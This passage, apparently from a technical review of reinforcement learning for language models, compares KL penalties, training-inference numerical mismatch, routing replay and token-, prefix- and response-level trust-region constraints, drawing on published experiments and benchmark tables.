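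Resets also weaken the limit, and the formula for the optimum shows by how much. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, every stretch multiplies the probabilities by another factor of *e*<sup>R/β</sup>. After *n* stretches,

$$\pi_n(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{nR(y)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum for a single penalty with coefficient β/*n*. In the three-response example, ten stretches at β = 1 would produce the values in the β = 0.1 column, with C at 0.84. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run had 26 stretches. Real runs may stop well short of the optimum in each stretch, so the formula shows how far resets allow a model to move but does not predict how far it will.

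*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses an exponential moving average of the policy as the reference, so the reference moves gradually. If the average keeps 99% of its old value at each step, the influence of the starting model halves about every 69 steps. Such a reference restrains sudden changes but eventually follows the policy, however far the policy moves.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for the success of resets in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that resets guide training toward flat regions, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the reward. On this view, resets help because they lead to flatter solutions, and staying close to the original model is not essential.

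### Why many recipes drop the penalty

DAPO's developers removed the penalty because they expected a model learning long chains of reasoning to move far from its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of openly released models, among the models trained without it on tasks with rule-based rewards. They explain that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. Shah and colleagues found that accuracy fell as β increased. DeepSeek reports that mathematics benefits from a weak penalty or none, while other domains need different strengths.

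Lambert argues that a program that checks answers is much harder to over-optimise than a learned reward model, so there is less need to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate.

By 2026, the practice of training without the penalty had spread to models that use tools. According to Lambert, GLM-5 removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy.

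*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. Lambert, who worked on it, says that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe has none. Instability increased when the agent took more than 10 turns and was absent below 5. He attributes it to long interactions, asynchronous generation and numerical mismatch, which make the model being trained differ from the policy that generated its rollouts. A penalty on distance from the starting model does not directly address that difference. Ai2's description of one released model, *tmax 9b* (2026), lists a β of 0 and DPPO's binary total variation mask with a threshold of 0.1.

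Developers can still measure the distance if they drop the penalty. Lambert shows a run on an Olmo model without the penalty (β = 0). The reward rose over about a million responses, while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated. He considers that healthy, and says that a very large divergence usually indicates a bug or a broken model.

### A limit on the whole run

A KL penalty toward the rollout policy in effect resets the reference at every batch. Defenders of a fixed reference can therefore argue that step limits cannot replace it, because small steps can still add up to a large distance from the initial model. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* studies the trade-off between staying near the initial model and staying near the current one.

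The formula for the optimum separates the two effects. Suppose each round includes a penalty toward the reference with coefficient β and another toward the latest policy, π<sub>n</sub>, with coefficient γ. The best next policy is

$$\pi_{n+1}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\frac{\beta}{\beta+\gamma}}\;\pi_n(y)^{\frac{\gamma}{\beta+\gamma}}\;e^{\frac{R(y)}{\beta+\gamma}}$$

Repeating this leads to π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)*e*<sup>R(y)/β</sup>, up to normalisation, whatever the value of γ. The reference penalty therefore affects the final policy, while the step penalty affects only how quickly training approaches it. If β is 0, there is no such endpoint, and the policy keeps concentrating on the responses with the highest reward.

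How tightly the reference penalty limits the run depends on β. Any policy that scores at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference does must satisfy

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\leq\frac{\text{gain in expected reward}}{\beta}$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, a β of 0.05 limits the average divergence to 20 nats per response. A β of 0.001 limits it to 1,000 nats, enough to make a response unrecognizable.

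A model may need to change far less to succeed. Suppose it answers a question correctly 25% of the time. It could reach 100% by dropping its wrong answers and keeping its correct ones in their old proportions. Its KL divergence from the reference model would then be log 4, or about 1.4 nats, for the whole response. With a reward of 0 or 1, the optimal policy approaches this one as β shrinks. A weak penalty can therefore select the policy closest to the reference from many equally successful ones.

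The same calculation suggests that a weak penalty need not lower final accuracy much. At a β of 0.05, the optimal policy answers this question correctly more than 99.99% of the time, compared with only 48% at a β of 1. This supports the complaint that strong penalties limit learning, but the main drawback of weak ones is more likely to be slower or noisier training. However, the calculation treats each question separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them and so may have to move further from the reference model.

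Developers who want to control the distance itself can adjust β during training. Lambert describes the controller in the first work to train language models on human preferences, by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019:

$$\beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\left(1+0.1\,\text{clip}\left(\frac{D_{\text{KL}}-D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right)\right)$$

While the divergence is twice the target, the penalty coefficient β rises by 2% per step and doubles in about 35 steps. As a result, runs with different random seeds end at about the same distance from the reference, which makes them easier to compare. Most developers have since returned to a small fixed coefficient or removed the penalty.

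## The case for removing the mismatch instead of constraining the update

Policy updates need limits because the model being trained differs from the one that generated its data. Some researchers prefer to reduce that difference at its source. If the two models assign nearly the same probabilities, every probability ratio is close to 1 and every divergence is close to 0. A token clip, a response clip and a divergence mask would then keep almost every gradient, so the choice among them would matter little.

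### The two parts of a token's ratio

Zheng and colleagues write the split between numerical mismatch and outdated weights as

$$\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}}_{\text{training-inference mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

π<sub>old</sub> is the probability that the training software computes for a token using the weights that generated the response. Suppose μ is 0.30, π<sub>old</sub> is 0.24 and π is 0.27. The mismatch factor is 0.8 and the staleness factor is 1.125, so the full ratio is 0.9. The full ratio is below 1 even though the update made the token more probable.

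Even a small mismatch can be harmful because it adds a systematic error to the gradient. When tokens come from π itself, the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the possible next tokens, so giving them all the same advantage has no effect on average. When they come from μ, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\mu}\bigl[\nabla\log\pi(v)\bigr]=-\nabla D_{\text{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$$

Li and colleagues, whose short runs separated numerical mismatch from outdated weights, explain that training on failed responses can widen the mismatch. A positive advantage pulls the training software's distribution towards the generation software's, and a negative one pushes it away. For example, if the generation software gives a word a probability of 0.6 and the training software gives it 0.5, a shared negative advantage lowers the 0.5 further.

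The two factors respond differently to correction. Li and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps. With fresh data and closely matched numerics, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5%. To create a numerical mismatch, they ran the generation software in FP8, an 8-bit number format, in one set of runs. In another set, they made the data stale by keeping the initial weights in the generation software throughout.

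| Correction | FP8 generation | Outdated weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance weights, capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Capped weights, with the average error subtracted | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Correction almost eliminated the loss from low numerical precision, but not the loss from outdated model weights. In a larger model, the importance weights stopped working at step 11, when the effective sample size (the share of the data that would give an equally precise estimate if every token counted equally) fell below half the batch. Li and colleagues therefore copy the current model weights to the generation software whenever this happens. Leaving the generator's weights unchanged for 40 steps is an extreme test, but it shows why correcting the numerics alone isn't enough.

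### Truncated importance sampling

Weighting each token by the full ratio π/μ cancels the systematic error at a given prefix. Truncated importance sampling caps that weight, or only its mismatch factor, at a constant *C*:

$$w_t=\min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)},\,C\right)$$

The cap prevents one numerical outlier from dominating the update, but it leaves some of the error uncorrected at every token whose ratio exceeds it. Rare tokens exceed it most often because their ratios vary most. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a cap that varies with the token's probability by limiting the change in its odds, which are its probability divided by the combined probability of all other tokens. If the odds can rise at most fivefold, the ratio can reach 4.8 for a token with probability 0.01 but only 1.09 for one with probability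 0.9. On three mixture-of-experts models, this rule had the highest average score among the methods tested.

Computing the mismatch factor separately requires an extra pass through the training software. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this pass accounts for about a quarter of the training computation. The paper also points out that the correction optimises the model as the training software runs it, whereas users receive answers from the generation software, and that no weighting can remove this limitation.

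*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides some evidence of this problem. In the first ten steps of a run on grade-school mathematics, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage. None did when the training and inference software computed identical probabilities.

### Routing replay

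A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to the experts with the highest scores, so rounding differences are most likely to change which experts are chosen when two scores are nearly tied. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in Qwen3-30B-A3B. With identical weights, about 10% of the routing decisions differed between generation and training, and 94% of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer.

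Routing replay, which fixes the choice of experts during an update, has two versions:

- R2, or vanilla routing replay, records the experts that the training software chose at the old weights and reuses them in every update on the batch. It prevents updates from changing the route.
- R3, or rollout routing replay, records the experts chosen during generation and reuses those. It also removes routing differences between the two kinds of software.

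Neither version fixes how much each expert contributes. Suppose two experts are active, and experts 2 and 3 have scores of 1.01 and 1.00 in the training software, behind expert 1 with 2.00. The training software would choose experts 1 and 2. If the generation software chose 1 and 3, R3 uses those two but computes their weights from the training scores:

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}}\approx0.73,\qquad\frac{e^{1}}{e^{2}+e^{1}}\approx0.27$$

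The gradient can still change the scores of the chosen experts.

Replay can introduce bias, because the optimiser improves a model with fixed routes while the deployed model chooses its own. R2 adds no bias in the first update on a batch, when the recorded routes are the ones the training software would choose anyway, but it does in later updates. R3 adds bias from the first update. *PR2* (2026) bounds the gradient error in terms of how outdated the replayed routes are.

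Ma and colleagues found that R3 halved the KL divergence between generation and training, from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 of a model without experts. It slowed training by 3.45%. They then trained an instruction-tuned version of the model for up to 180 steps, with one or eight updates per batch:

| Method | Updates per batch | Best average accuracy | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 | 48.8% | step 120 |
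| GSPO | 8 | 66.8% | none |
| GRPO with R3 | 8 | 68.1% | none |
| GSPO with R3 | 8 | 69.0% | none |
| GRPO | 1 | 62.2% | step 60 |
| GRPO with truncated correction | 1 | 66.2% | step 105 |
| GRPO with R3 | 1 | 71.8% | none |
| GRPO with both | 1 | 70.1% | none |

With eight updates, the scores under token and response limits differed by 18 points without replay but by only 1 point with it. GSPO stayed stable without replay, as its developers had claimed, although replay improved its score. The runs with one update used a higher learning rate, so the two halves of the table are not directly comparable.

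Numerical mismatch can grow during training, as it did in the runs that collapsed, although it stayed constant over the 40 steps that Li and colleagues studied. In the GRPO run with one update per batch, more than 10% of tokens eventually had probabilities that differed by more than a factor of 2 between the two kinds of software. With R3, the share of such tokens stayed below 0.01%.

### Higher-precision numerics

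Qi, Liu and colleagues trace much of the mismatch to BF16, the standard 16-bit number format for training. BF16 uses more of its bits for range and fewer for precision than the older FP16 format, so its rounding errors are larger. For example, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

FP16 has a much smaller range, so small gradients can round to zero. The usual remedy is to multiply the loss by a large number before computing gradients and divide the gradients by the same number afterwards.

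To compare algorithms, Qi and colleagues created a test of 1,460 problems that the initial model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, which the DPPO researchers later reused. They made four updates per batch. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% or 84% training accuracy, depending on the training package, and then collapsed. Adding a truncated token correction raised the peak to 82% or 88% but did not prevent the collapse. Rejecting whole responses with a large mismatch kept training stable and reached 95%, but learning was slow.

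In FP16, a plain policy gradient with the exact response ratio and no clip reached 99%, and GRPO, GSPO and the corrected versions performed almost identically. This is the most direct evidence that the unit of constraint matters little once the mismatch is small. The response ratio normally varies too much to be useful, but in FP16 it stayed close enough to 1 to work.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* eliminates the mismatch with VeXact, generation software that reproduces the training software's probabilities exactly. In one comparison, the researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B without clipping, making one update per batch. Training reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26 after step 280 with ordinary generation software, but reached 0.75 with VeXact. The validation score was 0.07 with the ordinary software and 0.53 with VeXact. Only the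 generation software differed, so numerical mismatch alone can make training fail.

Exact agreement requires slower calculations, and FP16 may overflow in very large models. Developers also use FP8 to speed up generation, which increases the mismatch again. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch is also an optimisation problem and that a suitable learning-rate schedule can fix it. In its experiments, importance corrections sometimes only delayed the collapse.

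### The Qwen team's experiments

Zheng and colleagues tested several of these repairs on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. They generated responses in FP8 and trained in BF16 to create a large mismatch. Each update used 1,024 responses to mathematics problems.

The first experiments made one update per batch, so the data were fresh and the clip had no effect. The plain policy gradient with token-level importance weights was the most stable method and scored highest. Removing the weights caused rapid collapse and a sharp fall in entropy. Dividing each response's gradient by its length kept training stable but lowered the score, as expected, because the first-order approximation doesn't include that step.

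In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, R3 reduced the mismatch but did not improve the score, and it did not prevent the collapse when they removed the importance weights. This contradicts Ma and colleagues, who found that R3 worked better than the correction. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the earlier runs were too short and that FP8 generation is a harder test. The FP8 explanation is more convincing, because Ma and colleagues' runs were long enough for the versions without replay to collapse. Replay can also align the routes but cannot undo the rounding errors that FP8 causes elsewhere in the model.

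Zheng and colleagues then generated larger batches and divided each among several updates:

| Updates per batch | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | importance weights suffice, and replay does not help |
| 2 | training needs both the clip and replay, and R2 works best |
| 4 | training needs both, and R3 works best |
| 8 | R3 works best, and R2 cannot keep training stable |

With two or four updates, removing either clipping or replay made training collapse early. Zheng and colleagues think R2 does better at two updates because it doesn't bias the first update. With more updates, keeping the routes consistent with generation matters more than avoiding that bias.

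The stable runs all reached similar peak scores, whether they used fresh or older data. In a separate test, models that started from three different sets of training examples also ended with similar scores. These results suggest that any method that keeps training stable can reach about the same accuracy. However, Zheng and colleagues tested only token-level clipping and left response-level clipping for later work.

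Hu (2025) proposes avoiding replay by using fresh data and masking tokens with extreme ratios. The Qwen results support using fresh data, since replay brought no benefit with one update per batch.

### DPPO's tests of the trust region

In the DPPO paper, Qi and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion about training without a constraint. They tested whether training needs a trust region at learning rates as low as 0.000001, using the same 1,460 problems but only BF16. With token-level importance weights and no mask, the mismatch grew and training then collapsed, while DPPO's divergence mask kept the mismatch small and training accuracy close to 100%.

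They then tested which policy the trust region should be measured from. MiniRL, the algorithm that Zheng and colleagues used, compares the updated probability with π<sub>old</sub>, which the training software recalculates. DPPO compares it with μ, the probability at generation. MiniRL collapsed, and so did a version of DPPO that used π<sub>old</sub> but was otherwise unchanged.

Whether the mask keeps a token's gradient can depend on which probability it uses as the starting point. Suppose a token in a failed response had a probability of 0.9 in the generation software but has 0.3 in the training software at the same weights. If the mask measures change from the recalculated 0.3, the probability has not changed, so the mask keeps the gradient and the update lowers the probability further. If it measures from the generation probability, the difference is already 0.6, so DPPO removes the gradient.

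In these tests, truncating the importance weight at 3 made two methods, MiniRL and the one without a mask, collapse sooner.

### How far the two sets of results agree

The experiments differ in several ways that could affect stability:

| | Zheng and colleagues | Qi and colleagues (DPPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 30 billion parameters, with experts | 1.5 billion parameters, without experts |
| Precision | FP8 generation, BF16 training | BF16 training |
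| Updates per batch | 1, 2, 4 or 8 | 4 |
| Responses per update | 1,024 | 128 |
| Longest response | 32,768 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
| Cap on the importance weight | 5 | none or 3 |

The two papers mostly agree on the need for a trust region. Zheng and colleagues trained successfully without a clip only when they made one update per batch. When they made four, as Qi and colleagues did, their training also collapsed without a clip.

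The FP16 result complicates that agreement, because a plain policy gradient succeeded with four updates and no clip on the same problems used to test DPPO. That policy gradient used the response ratio instead of token ratios, so the experiments differed in more than precision. Still, the need for a trust region evidently depends on the mismatch as well as the number of updates. FP16 also made training more stable on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 16 updates per batch, even for a method that capped the response ratio but had no clip.

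The findings on truncation can both hold because they come from different comparisons. Zheng and colleagues found that a capped correction worked far better than no correction, while Qi and colleagues found that training lasted longer with an uncapped correction than with a capped one. In the VeXact paper, combining a capped token correction with the rejection of badly mismatched responses almost matched training with no mismatch, so truncation is not always harmful.

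The disagreement about the starting point of the trust region is harder to resolve. In the Qwen experiments, MiniRL was stable with several updates per batch only when it used routing replay, which does not apply to the model in DPPO's tests. Replay is not a complete explanation, because R2 worked best at two updates even though it leaves the mismatch between generation and training in place. The Qwen experiments also used more responses per update, which may have helped, but neither team tested this.

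The VeXact experiments suggest that the mismatch matters more than which probabilities the ratio is measured from. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same 1,460 problems with GRPO's token clip and four updates per batch. With exact numerics, training reward stayed around 0.93. With ordinary generation software, training was unstable with both ratios. Reward fell to about 0.4 when they measured the ratio from the generation probabilities, and eventually to nearly zero when they measured it from recalculated ones.

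In asynchronous training, the age of the weights also matters. Li and colleagues found that clipping failed when they measured the ratio from the training model just before each batch, because this comparison left out the older weights that had generated the data. They got better results when they recalculated probabilities at those older weights and corrected the numerical mismatch separately. Recalculated probabilities can therefore work as the reference point for the ratio, at least in short runs, if another correction handles the numerical mismatch.

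Routing replay may also be less necessary with a different constraint. In larger runs on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with eight updates per batch, DPPO without replay outperformed GRPO and CISPO with R3. Adding R3 to DPPO improved its results further, so developers can benefit from both repairing the mismatch and constraining the update.

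## Which constraint gives stable training and better accuracy

Repairing the mismatch between generation and training makes the choice of constraint less important, but many large runs still have some mismatch and reuse each batch for several updates. Under those conditions, published comparisons mostly favour limits on the next-token distribution or the prefix over ordinary ratio clipping. They are weaker evidence about which granularity works best, because most of them also change how they measure policy change, the threshold or how they weight tokens.

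### CPPO's comparison on four models

The widest comparison is in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, by the Tencent researchers who developed CPPO. CPPO adds a running budget for accumulated change to DPPO's token limit and relaxes that limit towards the end of a response. The researchers trained four Qwen3 models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, without penalising divergence from a reference model. They tested each model on the AIME competitions of 2024, 2025 and 2026, with 16 answers per problem, and averaged the three scores. The table gives each method's highest average at any checkpoint within a fixed number of steps, which was the same for every method on a given model.

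| Method | What it uses | 1.7B | 1.7B-Base | 8B-Base | 30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | token ratio | 27.91 | 8.89 | 23.96 | 38.19 |
| CISPO | capped token weight | 28.82 | 11.87 | 29.58 | collapsed |
| MinPRO | smallest ratio in the prefix | 27.71 | 11.04 | 29.72 | 48.12 |
| DPPO | distribution at each token | 28.19 | 10.90 | 28.89 | 49.23 |
| TRM-Max | largest divergence in the response | 25.21 | 9.72 | 26.73 | 20.27 |
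| TRM-Avg | average divergence in the response | 26.87 | 11.70 | 27.98 | 48.96 |
| CPPO | distribution, position and prefix | 31.88 | 12.78 | 31.11 | 54.79 |

The "Base" models had no training after pretraining. TRM-Max and TRM-Avg are the two versions of Trust Region Masking, which rejects whole responses.

CPPO had the highest average on every model. Its comparison with DPPO is the most informative because both methods used the same distance estimate and basic token threshold. CPPO scored 1.9 to 5.6 points higher, which supports adding the position weights and the running budget.

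The table gives one score per method and model, with no measure of variation between runs. Each score is based on 1,440 answers to the 90 problems in the three competitions. CPPO's lead of 0.91 points over CISPO on the 1.7B base model is about 13 answers, and random sampling of answers alone could give each score a standard error of up to 0.9 points. Its lead of 5.56 points over DPPO on the 30B model is about 80 answers, which is too many for sampling to explain, although scores might also differ between training runs of the same method.

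The researchers link this larger lead to longer responses, in which an early change affects more text. But the 30B run also differed from the 1.7B runs in using a mixture-of-experts model, making eight updates per batch instead of two, and generating 16 responses per question instead of eight. Any of these differences could have made the running budget more useful.

In this experiment, scores depended far more on what a method measured than on whether it removed tokens or whole responses. The most useful comparison is between DPPO, which removes individual tokens, and TRM-Avg, which removes whole responses, because both measure changes in the next-token distribution. Their scores differ by at most 1.3 points on any model, with DPPO ahead on three of the four. On the 30B model, TRM-Avg and TRM-Max differ by 28.7 points although both remove whole responses, and GRPO and DPPO differ by 11 points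 although both work token by token.

### EPIC's comparison with token and response clipping

The CPPO table omits GSPO, the best-known response-level method. Li and colleagues compared it with EPIC, which limits the accumulated probability ratio of each prefix. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base for 300 steps, with eight updates on each batch of 512 responses. They evaluated the model every five steps, chose the checkpoint with the highest average over four mathematics competitions, and averaged the results of three runs per method.

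| Method | Unit of the clip | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | token | 23.61 | 16.81 | 69.48 | 4.72 | 28.65 |
| RIPO | token | 26.94 | 21.81 | 74.69 | 8.47 | 32.98 |
| DAPO | token | 31.67 | 24.03 | 76.25 | 9.86 | 35.45 |
| GSPO | response | 30.00 | 20.56 | 73.44 | 7.36 | 32.84 |
| CTPO | prefix | 30.14 | 20.97 | 76.04 | 8.75 | 33.98 |
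| EPIC | prefix | 38.06 | 25.28 | 77.92 | 16.11 | 39.34 |

RIPO adjusts each token's clipping range to its probability under the rollout policy.

EPIC's average was 6.50 points above GSPO's and 3.89 above DAPO's. Most of the lead over DAPO came from AIME 2024 and HMMT, and it was less than two points on the other two competitions. The repeated runs make this result more reliable than a single comparison, but the methods did not rank consistently by the unit they constrain. DAPO, which clips tokens, beat GSPO by 2.61 points, and the two prefix methods were 5.36 points apart.

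The clipping range had a large effect even with the unit held fixed. GRPO's range in this table was 0.8 to 1.2. In a separate set of runs, Li and colleagues raised its upper limit to 1.28, as DAPO does, and the average was 33.98, about five points higher than in the main comparison.

In the separate runs, GRPO with the higher limit scored 36.80 with the R2 version of routing replay and 36.43 with the R3 version. EPIC scored 38.10 without replay.

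EPIC also needed less memory. The median memory of the process that coordinates training was 77.5% lower than with R2 and 93.0% lower than with R3. Replay has to store an expert's index for every token, layer and active expert:

$$512\ \text{responses}\times18{,}432\ \text{tokens}\times48\ \text{layers}\times8\ \text{experts}\approx3.6\ \text{billion indices}$$

This takes 3.4 GiB at one byte per index. The R3 software used four bytes per index, which takes 13.5 GiB, so a more compact format would remove part of EPIC's advantage. The measurement covers only CPU memory in one process, so the percentage saving for the whole system is smaller.

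### DPPO's five settings

Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with GRPO and CISPO in five larger experiments, using about 13,000 mathematics problems and the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025. They plot the results throughout training, so a collapse is visible even if it came after a good checkpoint. DPPO ended training with a higher score than GRPO in all five experiments.

| Setting | Updates per batch | Longest response | Problems with the other methods |
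|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 8 | 16,384 tokens | CISPO collapsed, GRPO learned slowly |
| The same model with R3 | 8 | 16,384 tokens | both stayed below DPPO without R3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, already trained to reason | 8 | 16,384 tokens | GRPO collapsed |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4 | 8,000 tokens | CISPO declined, mainly on AIME 2025 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with small adapter weights (LoRA) | 8 | 8,000 tokens | CISPO's scores fluctuated |

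The second row is the strongest result for DPPO, because replay reduces the mismatch that makes token ratios unreliable.

All three methods measured change from the generation software's probabilities, so the choice of starting point does not explain the difference. The experiments support measuring changes in the distribution, but they do not compare a token limit with a response limit, because all three methods work on individual tokens.

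A wider ratio clip might have narrowed the gap between GRPO and DPPO. Qi and colleagues varied GRPO's upper limit but kept the lower one at 0.8, and every version scored below every version of DPPO. They did not test a reduced lower limit in this comparison. That was the more promising change, because the lower limit had mattered more for the speed of learning in their smaller experiment on rare tokens.

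### Why the results conflict

#### Trust Region Masking

Li and colleagues, who developed Trust Region Masking, trained stably with a limit on the largest divergence in a response. In the CPPO comparison, a run with the same kind of limit scored only 20.27 on the 30B model. The table gives each method's best checkpoint, so the run never scored higher, although *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* describes the result as a decline to 20.27. A late collapse alone therefore does not explain the low score.

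The threshold is one possible cause. The CPPO paper gives TRM's limits as 0.1 for the largest KL divergence and 0.002 for the average, and apparently tests each in its own table row. In the original experiments, each of those limits failed on its own, while stricter ones succeeded. But TRM-Avg did well in the CPPO comparison with the looser 0.002 limit, so the threshold is not a complete explanation.

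The experiments also differed in model and response length. The original ones used Qwen3-8B-Base, on which TRM-Max also beat GRPO in the CPPO comparison, by 26.73 to 23.96. TRM-Max failed on the mixture-of-experts model, where changes in routing cause isolated jumps in probability and responses could be twice as long. *FlashREINFORCE* points out that the largest divergence depends on the one token that changed most, so a longer response is more likely to exceed a fixed limit. If one token in 10,000 exceeded the limit, independently of the others, about 45% of responses with 8,000 tokens would stay within it, but only 20% of those with 16,000. Training would then use less data and favour short responses.

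The limit may have been too loose to stop small changes from accumulating, or so strict for long responses that the mask removed most of the batch. The proportion of responses that the mask rejected would distinguish between these explanations.

#### GSPO

GSPO's advantage over token clipping also varies from test to test. The following results all come from versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B with eight updates per batch:

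| Test | Token clip | GSPO | GSPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, without replay | 48.8 | 66.8 | 18.0 |
| Ma and colleagues, with R3 | 68.1 | 69.0 | 0.9 |
| Shen and colleagues | 57.0 | 59.1 | 2.1 |
| EPIC comparison, GRPO | 28.65 | 32.84 | 4.19 |
| EPIC comparison, DAPO | 35.45 | 32.84 | −2.61 |

The benchmarks differ, so scores in different rows are not comparable. GSPO's lead was largest where the token-clipped run collapsed, and it almost disappeared when replay kept both runs stable. In the EPIC comparison, GSPO scored lower than the token method with a higher upper limit. GSPO is clearly more robust than a poorly matched token clip, but these results do not show that it is better than a well-tuned one.

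#### Different baselines under the same name

"GRPO" also means different things in these tables. The EPIC researchers used a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, while the DPPO and CPPO researchers used upper limits of 1.27 and 1.28. In the EPIC runs, GRPO's entropy fell to around 0.01, so the model had almost stopped considering alternatives, while in the DPPO runs entropy became excessively high. Because the two versions failed in different ways, a result against one is poor evidence against the other.

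The amount of training differed too. The CPPO experiments generated 4,096 responses in each round, eight times as many as the EPIC experiments, and trained for more steps. In the CPPO comparison on the 30B model, GRPO scored 43.75 on AIME 2024, while EPIC won its own comparison with only 38.06 on the same competition and base model. Because the training differed, the two tables don't show that GRPO is better than EPIC, or that CPPO would beat EPIC in a direct test.

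#### The weighting of tokens and the age of the data

Another difference is whether the loss gives equal weight to every token or to every response. Suppose half the responses in a batch succeed with 1,000 tokens each, and half fail with 3,000 tokens each. If the baseline is the average reward of the batch, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. They cancel when every response has equal weight. With equal weight for every token, the average advantage is

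$$\frac{\sum_iA_iT_i}{\sum_iT_i}=\frac{0.5\times1{,}000-0.5\times3{,}000}{4{,}000}=-0.25$$

Here *A<sub>i</sub>* is the advantage of a response and *T<sub>i</sub>* its length. The failures now dominate the update simply because they are longer. *FlashREINFORCE* shows that this can ruin a run even if the constraint stays the same. It continued training a stable model with each weighting for about 150 updates. The proportion of responses cut off at the length limit rose from 18.8% to 45.3% when every token had equal weight, and was 17.2% when every response had equal weight.

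GRPO's baseline reduces this problem because it compares responses to the same question, which often have similar lengths. But EPIC's objective weights responses equally, while DAPO's original recipe weights tokens equally, so a comparison between the two can reflect this difference in weighting as well as the difference in clipping.

The age of the data also matters. In the FlashREINFORCE experiments, average accuracy was 28.45% with 800 updates on separately collected batches and 26.80% with 800 updates on larger batches, each split into quarters for four successive updates. Both runs used 102,400 responses, the same weights and the same gate. A comparison of constraints may therefore give a different result with eight updates per batch than with two.

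#### Checkpoints and researchers

Choosing the best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test problems raises every score, and it most helps methods whose accuracy fluctuates most. If a model's true accuracy is constant but its measured accuracy varies with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 60 independent measurements will be about 2.3 points too high on average. The CPPO and EPIC papers apply their selection rule to all methods, which is fairer than stopping some runs early, but the rule hides when a run failed and favours a method that peaks and then fails over one that stays slightly below the same peak. The CPPO table lists "collapse" instead of a score for CISPO on the 30B model, although that run lasted until step 215 and must have had a best checkpoint before then.

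Each new method also won in its own developers' tests, but they ran competing methods with their published settings, which may not suit a different model or number of updates. It is therefore useful to see how a method performs as a baseline in other developers' tests. DPPO beat GRPO in *Stale but Stable* and on three of the four models in the CPPO comparison. On the fourth, a 1.7B model, their scores differed by only 0.28 points. The CPPO result is only partly independent, because Zhou helped develop both DPPO and CPPO. CISPO's results are much less consistent. It came second on both 1.7B models in the CPPO comparison and was the best existing method on a 30B model in the ESPO tests, but it collapsed on the 30B base model in both the CPPO and DPPO experiments.

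### Other models and agent tasks

Most of this evidence comes from Qwen3 models and competition mathematics. Qi and colleagues also tested DPPO on OctoThinker-3B-Hybrid-Base, a Llama-family model, and trained a small Qwen3 model on abstract puzzles and a multi-turn Sudoku game. They changed only the mask, from a ratio clip to a limit on total variation distance. DPPO learned faster in most of these tests and sometimes reached a higher final reward.

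They also trained Gemma-2-9B-It, a Google model, on open-ended requests, with a separate reward model scoring the responses. DPPO raised the score faster and higher than GRPO did. This extends the result to another model family and a noisier reward, but a higher score does not necessarily mean a better answer.

*FlashREINFORCE* compares its response-level gate with GRPO for training agents, using mathematics problems on which the model can run Python code. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with GRPO stopped using the tool within about 200 steps. After 600 steps it averaged 30.3% accuracy, while the same model trained with FlashREINFORCE averaged 37.0% and made 3.25 tool calls per response. After 800 steps, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 67.1% with FlashREINFORCE and 60.3% with GRPO, even though FlashREINFORCE used data about eight updates old and GRPO used data only one update old.

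The gate accounts for only part of these leads. FlashREINFORCE also samples one response per question instead of four and computes advantages differently. Without the gate, the 30B model still scored 64.0% after 1,000 steps. The smaller model's loss of tool use may be unrelated to the constraint, because a model trained with FlashREINFORCE also stopped calling the tool, and its accuracy fell to 9.8%, when the learning signal from failed responses was removed.

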